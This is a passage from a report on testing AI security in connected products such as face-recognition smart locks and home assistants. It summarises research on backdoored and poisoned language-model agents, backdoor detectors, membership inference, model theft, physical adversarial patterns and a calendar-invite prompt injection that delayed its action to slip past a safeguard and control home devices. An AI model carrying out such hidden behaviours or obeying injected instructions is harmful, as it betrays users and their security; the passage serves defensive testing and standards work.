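Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, so the figure of 250 is not a general danger threshold. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

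Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target company's machines. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's website. When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones.

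That attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1 per cent of the text, which is far more than 250. Hu and colleagues tested smaller numbers only with a different trigger, a rare string of symbols. At the full rate, this trigger worked on 10.5 per cent of prompts. With 2,500 documents, it still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run.

Larger models are not always more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted text in public web discussions to make models favour one name over another, without any trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The two experiments differ in the attacker's goal and in model size, so a tester can't infer from size alone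 how much of the poisoning's effect will survive.

### Why standards fall back on records of origin

Reading the training data is impractical at this scale. The largest dataset used by Souly and colleagues would contain about 155 million documents if each were the same length as the poisoned ones. A tester who drew documents at random would have to read about 1.8 million to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents.

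The tester would also have to recognise the poisoned text. Gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues got their best results with ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Documents that imitated a conversation with the agent were easier to filter out and much less effective. Automatic filters also have to be nearly perfect, because a filter that catches 90 per cent of 2,500 poisoned documents misses 250.

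ETSI therefore requires developers to record where public training data came from. If somebody later discovers that a website was corrupted, the developer can identify the models trained on it. But the record can't show that the website was clean when the developer copied it.

A standard could also require the developer to store a digital fingerprint of each data file when collecting it, which would reveal later tampering. It could also require an assessor to plant poisoned documents in a copy of the data and count how many the developer's filter catches. If the filter catches all of 299 planted documents, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such documents. A filter that passes may still miss poison written in another style, so the assessor would have to vary the documents and keep them secret.

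### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A lock maker who buys a face-recognition model usually does not get its training data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up its TrojAI programme for buyers in this position. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several years of tests in which research teams submitted detectors and NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models the teams had not seen. Most detectors used one of two methods.

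In weight analysis, the tester collects some models known to be clean and others known to have backdoors, then calculates statistics about each model's parameters, such as the average and largest values in every layer. The tester trains a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. The method is fast and needs no test photographs, but it works best on small models. A large network doing a simple task has so much spare capacity that a backdoor barely affects the statistics.

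In trigger reconstruction, the tester uses the gradient to search for one pattern that changes the model's answer on many inputs. For the lock, adding this pattern to any stranger's photograph would make the model report a match. If a very small pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The search takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models.

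They report results as an AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best results from three teams that worked on trigger reconstruction.

| Test round | Models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 |
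| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Agents trained by trial and error | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Network security models | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 |

An AUC above 0.9 is good for research but may not be good enough for a buyer. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 models on the market have backdoors, the detector flags 9 of them, along with 99 clean models.

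### Where detection failed

The perfect score for language models came from an easy test. The models were all fine-tuned versions of one public model with 7 billion parameters, and the test included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and an earlier test on question-answering models showed only a slight drop. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so less reliable backdoors are a realistic threat.

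Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. One team's detector did well on the image classifiers of December 2020 but poorly on those of the rounds before and after. Changes in how long or how fast the developer had trained a model could also make detectors less accurate. A laboratory would therefore have to calibrate its detector on models like the one under test, which means training clean and backdoored versions of that model.

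False alarms came partly from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that works like a trigger although nobody planted it. This makes it hard to accuse a supplier of sabotage, but the trigger's origin matters less for a security test. If a small pattern lets any stranger open the lock, the lock should fail the test whether or not somebody planted the weakness.

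Removing a backdoor is harder still. The programme scored each repair as the share of the attack's success it eliminated times the share of the model's ability it preserved. In one published snapshot of the language-model results, the best repair scored 0.52 out of 1.

### Backdoors in language models

Searching for a trigger as if it were a small patch works poorly when the trigger is made of words, because there are far too many phrases to search. BAIT, a detector built by a team led from Purdue University, searches for the hidden response instead. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty across many ordinary prompts. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. The attackers' responses in this test were fixed sentences, which are the easiest kind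 to find with this method.

Microsoft's scanner uses the model's memory of its own poisoning. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples, trigger included, when a tester enters only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from this prompt, using different settings for how the model chooses words.
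2. It extracts fragments that recur in the outputs.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from the normal one.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed hidden responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20 per cent would still raise no alarms about one time in eighteen. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's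 files and works less well when the hidden response varies, as with insecure program code.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained to send out the user's credentials only when the date in its instructions fell in 2026, so tests run only with 2025 dates would have shown nothing unusual.

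Testers also have to decide what counts as finding a backdoor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) was tried on a model whose trigger was a marked form of the word "deployment". It ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor. Investigators can use such a result to decide where to look, but a supplier could reasonably object to failing a test because of it. A reconstructed trigger that activates the backdoor is much stronger evidence, because anyone can repeat the demonstration.

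A standard could require the supplier to give a laboratory the model's files. It could also require the laboratory to report its detector's error rates on reference models. For agents, the standard could require testers to vary dates, file names and other parts of the agent's environment, and the maker to limit which commands the agent may run without approval. Hu and colleagues favour checks on an agent's actions because they work whatever the trigger is.

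### Measuring whether a model reveals its training data

In membership inference, the attacker uses a model's answers to decide whether a record x was in its training set D. As *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) sets out, this is a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: x ∉ D  versus  H₁: x ∈ D

The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. But high confidence alone is weak evidence that a photograph was in the training data, because some photographs are easy for any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) addressed this with the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The attacker trains many stand-in models, some with the photograph and some without it, and checks which group the target model's confidence resembles more.

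*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also describes a version that needs less computation because it uses only stand-ins trained without the photograph. The attacker converts each model's confidence p in the right answer into a score, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve. If the stand-ins' scores average 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the target model is 99 per cent confident, its score is 4.6. Only about 0.5 per cent of models trained without the photograph would score that high. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would therefore not conclude that the photograph was in the training data, but would do so if the confidence were 99.9 per cent, which gives a score of 6.9.

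Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should report how many members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, instead of its average accuracy. An example shows why. Two attackers each examine 10,000 people whose faces were in the training data and 10,000 whose faces were not:

| Result | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members it calls members (true positives) | 5,500 (55%) | 100 (1%) |
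| Non-members it calls members (false positives) | 4,500 (45%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 50.45% |
| Share of its "member" verdicts that are right | 55% | 91% |

Attack B identifies 100 people as part of the training data with 91 per cent certainty, even though its average accuracy is hardly better than random guessing. Attack A gives little reason to believe any of its results. If the training data came from a clinic, attack B could reveal that those 100 people were patients.

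The 91 per cent figure holds only if half the candidates are members. If only 1 in 100 were, attack B would wrongly identify about ten people as members for every one it identified correctly, so a standard might need a lower false-positive rate for some uses. Measuring a lower rate requires more test subjects, because even ten false positives among 10,000 people are consistent with a true rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent.

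The attack needs only the model's outputs, but a laboratory cannot score it without knowing who was in the training data. The laboratory also needs the maker's training method to build realistic stand-ins for the model. Training dozens of these is affordable for a small face-recognition model but not for the largest language models. For the lock, the standard should require the test to count people rather than photographs, because a supplier may have used many pictures of the same person.

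### Stealing a model through queries or from the device

An attacker can copy a model by training another on its answers, and the choice of queries matters as well as their number. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) used relevant and varied texts as queries. Their copies behaved more like the original than copies made by earlier methods, and needed fewer queries.

Some attackers can recover a model's exact parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The result shows that a service can disclose parameters its owner never meant to publish, although one layer is far from a complete model.

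To test a limit on queries, a laboratory can first try to exceed it, for example by spreading requests over several accounts. It can then build the best copy of the model it can with the queries the limit allows. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, ten accounts could make 3.65 million queries in a year. The threat model therefore has to state how many accounts and how much time the attacker has, and the report should show how the copy improves as the number of queries grows.

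The Sichuan association measures model theft by how often the copy agrees with the original. This does not work for a lock that outputs only "resident" or "stranger". A more useful test is to design printed spectacles that fool the copy and count how many also fool the original.

Query limits don't protect a model that an attacker can read from the device. An attacker could buy the lock, open it and copy the data from its storage chip, or connect to a repair port. If the model file is encrypted, the attacker could try to capture the key or the decrypted parameters while the lock is running. A laboratory can test this by giving specialists several locks, specified equipment and a fixed number of days, and failing the lock if they recover a working model.

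### Which tests could support a pass mark

The table shows how much of this work a laboratory could do with only a purchased product or an account, and what else it would need for the rest.

| Fault | Possible from outside | Needed from the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Almost nothing | Data, records of origin and access to the filter |
| Backdoor | Trying likely triggers, dates and settings | Model files, and reference models for calibration |
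| Training-data leak | Sending the queries | List of training subjects and the training method |
| Theft through queries | Building a copy and testing the limit | Logs, to check whether the maker noticed |
| Theft from the device | Opening the lock and reading its memory | Original file, to confirm an exact copy |

The membership test comes closest to supporting a numerical pass mark, at least for small models. It has a clear metric, a published attack and a baseline from random guessing, which identifies 0.1 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A standard could set a limit slightly above that, but it would have to name the attack and be updated when a stronger one appears. LiRA was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks, so a model that passed the year before could have failed badly against it.

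A standard could reject a model if a backdoor scan finds a working trigger, but a clean scan is not yet enough to pass one, because it is little evidence against triggers the detector was not built to find. For poisoned data, the most an assessor can check today is whether the records are complete and whether the filter catches planted examples. Trying to read the model from a smart lock's memory is the test most like drilling a lock cylinder, because a standard can set the tools and time allowed, and it is clear whether the specialists have extracted the model.

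## What changes when the model is inside a connected product?

Standards for connected products also apply to a model built into a lock or a speaker. Some of these standards already have detailed test procedures, which cover passwords, software updates and network interfaces. The procedures barely test what a model has learned, so a lock that uses face recognition could pass them all and still open for a stranger wearing glasses printed with a pattern that fools the model.

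### What the standard for consumer devices tests

The main European standard is EN 303 645. The current version, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), covers household devices that connect to a network, including door locks, cameras, speakers, toys and home assistants. It has 13 groups of security provisions, on subjects such as default passwords, updates and secure communication, but none of the group headings concerns the behaviour of an AI model.

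ETSI wants to stop "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses", such as guessing an easy password. It does not focus on sophisticated attacks or those that need sustained physical access to the device. A burglar who buys an identical lock and spends two days designing spectacles to fool it is well outside this threat model.

The tests are in a companion document, TS 103 701, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021). The maker declares which provisions the product meets and describes how. A laboratory, which may belong to the maker, then checks both the description and the device. Provision 5.1-5 is a good example. As reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, it requires a mechanism that makes brute-force attacks over a network impracticable, unless the device lacks the resources for one. In a brute-force attack, the attacker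 tries one password after another. The test has four steps:

1. The laboratory judges whether the mechanism the maker describes, such as a delay after failed attempts, would make the attack impracticable.
2. It scans the device for network logins that the maker has not documented.
3. It tries to brute-force each documented login.
4. It passes the device if the mechanism is adequate, every login it found is documented, and nothing suggests that the protection works differently from the description.

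ETSI leaves the choice of tools and the number of attempts to the laboratory. That matters less here than in a test of a model, because the laboratory can calculate how strong the protection is. If a lock allows five guesses a minute, an attacker can make 7,200 a day and would need about 83 million years to try every eight-character password of letters and digits. Nobody can make a similar calculation when testing a model against all the spectacles a person might wear.

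The provision also applies only to attacks over a network, so it does not limit how many pairs of spectacles a stranger can try in front of the camera. ETSI recognises biometric logins and gives a fingerprint scanner as an example, but none of its authentication provisions limits how often a scanner may accept the wrong person.

Provision 5.13-1 of ETSI (2020) is the closest to a test of the model. It requires the software to validate data from users, other programs and networks. The laboratory checks that the device rejects data of the wrong type, value, quantity or order, and can use a fuzzer, a tool that generates unexpected inputs. The provision covers the camera's pictures because the camera counts as a user interface. Validation keeps malformed data from disrupting the software, but a picture of a stranger in printed spectacles has every pixel in the permitted range, so it would pass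 validation even if the model misread it.

The rules on storing secrets are less clear about model parameters. ETSI requires protection for confidential information whose disclosure could compromise the device, and gives keys and passwords as examples. A face-recognition model's parameters arguably qualify, since they help an attacker design spectacles that fool the model. A standard for smart products could settle this by adding model parameters to the examples.

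ETSI has also written specifications for particular products. *Requirements for Residential Smart Door Locking Devices* (2024) adds requirements for credentials and for mechanical and electromechanical security. *Requirements for Smart Voice-controlled Device* (2024) notes that such devices usually train a model on the user's voice, but raises this as a privacy problem.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

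EN 303 645 is voluntary, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes cybersecurity a legal condition for selling connected products. Makers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems begin nine days earlier, on 2 December 2027.

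The Act requires stricter assessment for products it calls "important", which it divides into two classes. The household products in the table are all in Class I, the lower class. The table gives the Act's wording for them, as reproduced by Springlex, and the draft standards listed by ETSI (2025).

| Product | What the Act covers as important | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Locks and cameras | Smart home products with security functions, including door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarms | EN 304 632 |
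| Home assistants | General-purpose virtual assistants for the home | EN 304 631 |
| Toys | Connected toys that interact socially, for example by speaking or filming, or that track location | EN 304 633 |
| Wearables | Certain products that monitor health, and some made for children | A separate ETSI draft |

The maker of a Class I product can do its own assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards, but none are available yet. On 11 November 2026, the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the EU had not cited any standard under the Act in its Official Journal. ETSI's 17 product drafts had finished public enquiry and were awaiting a formal vote. Two general standards are further along, and Applus+ Laboratories' *CRA requirements standards mapping* gives November 2026 as their expected publication date. If the EU has not cited the lock standard by December 2027, the lock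 maker will probably need an outside assessor.

ETSI's draft standard for home assistants, *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), shows how little these standards may require of the model. It has technical requirements on passwords, updates, encryption, logging and recovery after a power cut, among other things, but no heading in clauses 5.2 to 5.15 refers to adversarial examples, prompt injection or poisoned training data. The requirements to validate and sanitise external data could in principle cover injected instructions, but they share one page with four other requirements, which leaves little room to describe an attack test.

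The draft also requires access control and authentication for "functions whose use can cause harm", which could still limit the harm from a misled model. If unlocking the door is such a function, the assistant would have to verify who is asking, however convincing the command sounds.

The Act's scope also affects who tests the model. The Act covers remote processing if the product needs it to work and the maker designed it or had it designed. A company whose smart lock matches faces on the company's own server therefore has to secure that processing too. The Act does not treat cloud services designed outside the maker's responsibility as part of the product. If a smart speaker uses a language model rented from another company, the speaker could therefore be assessed without anyone testing whether the model that interprets its commands can withstand attacks.

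A supplier that sells a complete face reader to lock makers may come under a different draft, prEN 40000-10. The draft covers access-control readers, including biometric ones, according to DIN's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for products* (2026).

### How compliance counts towards the AI Act

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) lets one assessment cover cybersecurity under both the CRA and the AI Act. If a connected product is also a high-risk AI system and meets the CRA's essential requirements, authorities treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker's declaration of conformity must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The maker must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

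The maker must still address attacks on the model, because Article 15 covers poisoning and adversarial examples. Password and update tests would not show protection against either, so the maker would need other evidence, such as tests under prEN 18282.

Most smart locks will never reach that point, because they are probably not high-risk. The European Parliament and Council also made clear in July 2026 that building an AI system into a regulated product does not by itself give the system a safety function. The Cyber Resilience Act still applies to these locks. Its requirements are technology-neutral, so a regulator could decide that a lock fooled by spectacles lacks an appropriate level of security, but would have no standard test to prove it.

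### Chinese product standards

China's general security specification for smart homes, GB/T 41387-2022, sets requirements and test methods for devices, gateways, control apps and service platforms. It has no separate category for AI models, so a model would be tested only as software on a device or platform.

TC260's door-lock standard is a more suitable place for a test with printed spectacles because it covers face recognition. The drafters would have to treat face recognition as a target for attack, not only as another way to unlock the door.

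GB/Z 177-2026, a newer national guidance document, sets intelligence grades for AI devices. Guidance documents, marked "GB/Z", are weaker than recommended standards. According to CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* (2026), two general standards define the grades and test methods, and others apply them to particular products. The first batch covers phones, computers, televisions, smart glasses, vehicle cockpits, speakers and earphones, but not locks.

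CGTN mentions no security tests, and the stated aims are to standardise evaluation, encourage better products and protect consumers' experience. Buyers could easily misread the grades. A speaker that can carry out more tasks on its own may earn a higher grade, but it also gives an attacker more to misuse. To use these grades for security, a regulator would need to add a separate grade for resistance to attack.

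### Attacks through cameras and microphones

Attacks on finished products have to work despite printing, distance and changing light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack worked in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8 per cent of video frames taken from a moving car.

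The classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues attacked a model that both finds and classifies objects. Indoors, the model failed to recognise altered stop signs in more than 85 per cent of frames. Outdoors, it failed in 72.5 per cent of frames when a printed poster covered the whole sign, and in 63.5 per cent with stickers alone.

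These percentages are not the share of cars that would miss the sign, because a car sees a sign in many frames, and successive frames are so similar that errors tend to occur in consecutive frames. The models are also eight years old, so the results are better evidence about how to run such a test than about today's cars. The drop between the laboratory and the street suggests that testing only indoors would overstate the danger, though it could understate it if the attacker had designed the stickers for daylight.

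Some attacks on voice assistants depend on the microphone more than on the model. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues shifted spoken commands to frequencies above 20 kilohertz, which people cannot hear. The microphone's electronics distort the signal, and this recreates the original speech, so the assistant receives an ordinary command. The attack worked on assistants such as Siri and Alexa, but only from less than two metres away.

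Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) removed most of that limit in *Light Commands*. They varied the brightness of a laser to match a spoken command and aimed it at a microphone, which responded as if to sound. The attack worked from up to 110 metres, including from one building to another. They also found that assistants often did little to check who was speaking, so an attacker could use the laser to unlock a front door fitted with a smart lock.

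A test of the speech model alone would have found nothing wrong in either case, because the model correctly recognised the words it received. The faults were in a microphone that picked up ultrasound or light, and in a product that opened the door without checking who gave the command.

In 2025 Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that an attacker could operate household devices remotely. They hid instructions in a calendar invitation and sent it to someone who used Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation, including the hidden instructions. To get past a safeguard, the instructions told it to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as "thanks". It then switched off lights, opened shutters or turned on a boiler.

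The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios and rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical. That figure reflects their judgement of likelihood and harm, so it cannot be compared with the attack success rates from prompt-injection benchmarks. Google introduced further defences after they reported the problem. Because the attacker never touched the boiler or its controls, the demonstration is still strong evidence that a product test must include every source the assistant reads.

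### What a physical test has to fix

Two laboratories will get comparable results only if the standard specifies the physical conditions as well as the attack.

| What to fix | Attack on a camera | Attack on a microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | From the face or sign to the lens | From the loudspeaker or laser to the microphone |
| Angle | Position of the head or sign | Direction of the sound or beam |
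| Surroundings | Daylight, dusk, porch lamp, low sun | Silence, traffic, a television |
| Attack equipment | Printer, paper, size of the printed area | Loudspeaker, frequency, volume, laser power |
| Trials | Number of people, and tries for each | Number of commands, and tries for each |
| Success | The bolt opens | The product carries out the command |

The laboratory should also test several units of the product, because cameras and microphones vary slightly between units and an attack tuned to one unit may fail on another.

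How the laboratory combines the results matters as much as the conditions it tests. Three distances, three angles and three kinds of light make 27 combinations. Suppose the spectacles always open the lock at dusk, close up and facing straight ahead, but never in any other combination. The average success rate is 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent, so the lock would pass a limit of 5 per cent. But a burglar who knows which combination works can open the lock every time. The limit should therefore apply to the worst combination.

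Testing each of 59 strangers in all 27 combinations would take 1,593 sessions. To save time, the laboratory can first try every combination with a few people, then test all 59 only in the conditions where the attack came closest to succeeding. It should choose those conditions before the main test and recruit new people for that test, so that chance results from the first round aren't counted twice.

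### How the product can make up for a weak model

Adding a second factor makes the lock much harder for a burglar to open if the lock requires both factors. Suppose spectacles fool the camera 20 per cent of the time, and the lock allows five guesses at a four-digit code, so a burglar has a 0.05 per cent chance of guessing it. If the two are independent, the burglar has a 0.01 per cent chance of opening a lock that requires both. If the lock instead accepts the code alone, for residents the camera fails to recognise, the burglar needs only one of the two to work, and the chance rises to 20.04 per cent. Both locks could be labelled "face and code", so the test report has to record how the lock combines the two factors.

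Limits on actions work even when an attacker fully controls the model's output. For example, an assistant could lock the door and change the lights on its own but need approval on the owner's phone to unlock the door. The approval should come through a channel separate from the conversation, because in the calendar attack an ordinary reply was enough to trigger the hidden instruction. A laboratory can test such a limit without finding a working injection, by giving the assistant the harmful command directly and seeing whether the door opens.

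The lock also needs to fail safely. ETSI recommends that devices keep working locally when they lose their network connection. If a lock matches faces on a server, an attacker might jam the Wi-Fi to force it to use a weaker model on the device. The laboratory should therefore repeat the spectacles test with the network disconnected. It should also check that residents can still get out.

The product can also make a weak model more dangerous. If several lock makers store the same model on their devices, an attacker who extracts one copy may be able to use it to develop a pattern that opens all their locks.

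A retrained model protects only the locks that install it, so slow updates leave locks exposed. The ETSI draft for home assistants requires automatic security updates but also provides for users to postpone them or switch them off. A lock's maker could first send a smaller update that requires a code as well as a face until the new model is ready.

### When to test the product instead of the model

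A laboratory should test the finished product whenever the sensor or another safeguard could change the outcome. This applies to attacks that use printed spectacles, altered signs or inaudible commands, because they reach the model through hardware. It also applies to assistants that control devices, because the harm depends on which actions the product allows. The acceptance criterion should be whether a physical event occurs, such as a lock's bolt opening, rather than whether the model produces a wrong score.

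Suppliers still need to test the model alone, since they may not know which products it will go into. Such a test can also reveal a weakness that another safeguard hides. That weakness matters again if the lock maker changes the camera or drops the code.

For the face-recognition lock, the supplier should attack the model with full access to its parameters and give the lock maker the most successful patterns. The lock maker's laboratory should print these patterns, design some of its own and try them on the finished lock. If the lock opens, it fails, even if the model passed its own test. If the lock stays shut although the model failed, it can pass, provided that the owner cannot switch off the safeguard that kept it shut and the laboratory has attacked that safeguard too.

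## What does the testing of face and fingerprint recognition show?

Laboratories already test face and fingerprint sensors against attack, using published methods and numerical pass marks. Their experience shows that such tests are workable when the attacks are physical fakes of known kinds. It is weaker evidence that testing is workable for attacks designed against a particular model, because the main testing schemes mostly leave these out.

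In a presentation attack, someone shows a sensor a fake, such as a mask, a printed face or a gelatine fingerprint. The international standard for testing defences against these attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It covers how to measure and report the results, and certification schemes set the pass marks.

### Why each kind of fake gets its own result

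ISO/IEC groups fakes into "species". A species consists of all the fakes that testers make with one recipe, such as paper masks of different people made in the same way. The main measures are:

| Measure | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate | Fakes of one species that the fake detector takes for genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate | Genuine presentations that the detector takes for fakes |
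| Impostor attack presentation accept rate | Fakes of one species that the whole system accepts |
| False reject rate | Genuine users whom the whole system refuses |

The third measure matters most for a door lock, because a fake must both get past the detector and match a resident to open the lock. The fourth shows whether a lock stops fakes by rejecting everyone, including residents.

ISO/IEC uses an example with ten species to show why an average can mislead. If testers present each species 100 times to two systems, the results are:

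| Fakes accepted | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the species | 0 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| The tenth species | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Average | 10% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. ISO/IEC considers System 1 less secure unless something prevents attackers from using that species. Testers therefore rate each species separately and, for a given level of attacker effort, report the result for the most successful one.

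Even so, a laboratory cannot test a representative sample of fakes. Fake fingerprints vary in material, thickness, moisture and temperature, and ISO/IEC estimates that tens of thousands of kinds are possible. A more skilled tester may also get a higher error rate with fakes made from the same recipe, and ISO/IEC accepts that laboratories may not reproduce each other's error rates. Biometric testing therefore depends on the tester's skill, as do attacks on image and language models.

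### FIDO certification

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes signing in without passwords, publishes one set of pass marks in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). An accredited laboratory enrols 15 people and makes 14 species of fake for each, 210 in all. It presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 tries per species and 2,100 in total. At 30 seconds each, the tries take 17.5 hours, though making the fakes takes much longer.

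FIDO sorts attacks by the attacker's time, skill and equipment, and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data:

| Level | Time and skill | Examples for faces | Species tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day, no special skill | Printed photo, photo on a phone, deepfake video made from one photo | 6 |
| B | Under a week, proficient | Paper mask, video of the person, deepfake made from several images | 8 |
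| C | Over a week, expert | Silicone or theatrical mask | None |

The laboratory must design four of the eight Level B species for the technology under test. It must also check that its fakes are good enough, for example by showing that they match the victim on a system without fake detection. This check has the same purpose as the reference lock in the spectacles test. FIDO's secretariat compares different laboratories' recipes, which should reduce the differences that ISO/IEC describes.

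For the stricter certificates, a sensor may accept no more than 7 per cent of the fakes of any one type, or 10 out of 150. For the other certificates, the limit is 15 per cent, or 22 out of 150. Software that compares a selfie with an identity document must also accept fewer than 4 per cent of the fakes of all types combined.

FIDO tightened these limits, then added a looser one. In a January 2018 draft it allowed up to 50 per cent for any species, but set a limit of 20 per cent for five of the six Level A species and three of the four at Level B. It moved to 7 per cent in August 2020. In September 2021 it added the 15 per cent tier, raised the number of Level B species from six to eight and cut the number of test subjects from 25 to 15. It added deepfake videos in 2023.

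The limit for each species still allows a sensor to fail more often for some people than for others. All ten permitted successes could come from the fake of one person, so a sensor could earn the stricter certificate even if a photograph of one user in 15 fools it every time. The 15 per cent limit would allow this for two users. A lock standard should therefore also limit the number of successes against any one resident.

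The limits also apply to single transactions, and the laboratory normally switches off any cap on repeated tries. FIDO gives the example of a device that allows five transactions before it asks for something else, such as a PIN. If each transaction has an independent 7 per cent chance of success, the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting in within the five.

FIDO's requirements are also inconsistent about how often a sensor may accept a stranger who makes no effort to deceive it. For the BioLevel 2 certificate, the limit is 1 per cent in the table of criteria but 0.01 per cent in the text. Laboratories seem to follow the table, since Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* gives 1 per cent as the benchmark for a fingerprint sensor certified at Level 2. A similar mistake in a lock standard could lead two laboratories to apply limits that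 differ by a factor of 100.

### Android's classes

Google decides what a phone's sensor may unlock based partly on how often the sensor accepts fakes. The limits below come from the compatibility requirements for Android, Google's operating system, and from the accompanying test guide, *Measure biometric unlock security*.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fakes | 7% | 20% | 30% |
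| Level A fakes | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level B fakes | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Any single species | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| May unlock | Phone, apps and the cryptographic keys that apps use | Phone and apps, but not those keys | Phone only |
| Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Google introduced the 7 per cent limit in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication*. Sensors above the limit could unlock a phone but not authorise payments that depend on the protected keys. It would be sensible to link test results to permitted uses in other products too. For example, a face reader that accepts too many fakes could still be allowed to turn on the hall light, but not to open the front door.

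Google's test has two phases. In the first, the tester looks for the sensor's weakest point by bending a printed photo at the cheeks, changing the light, smudging the lens and moving the fake in steps of ten degrees. In the second, the tester uses the best position found for each type of fake on at least ten people, with at least ten tries each. This is closer to what an attacker who could practise on a similar device would do than a test from one fixed position.

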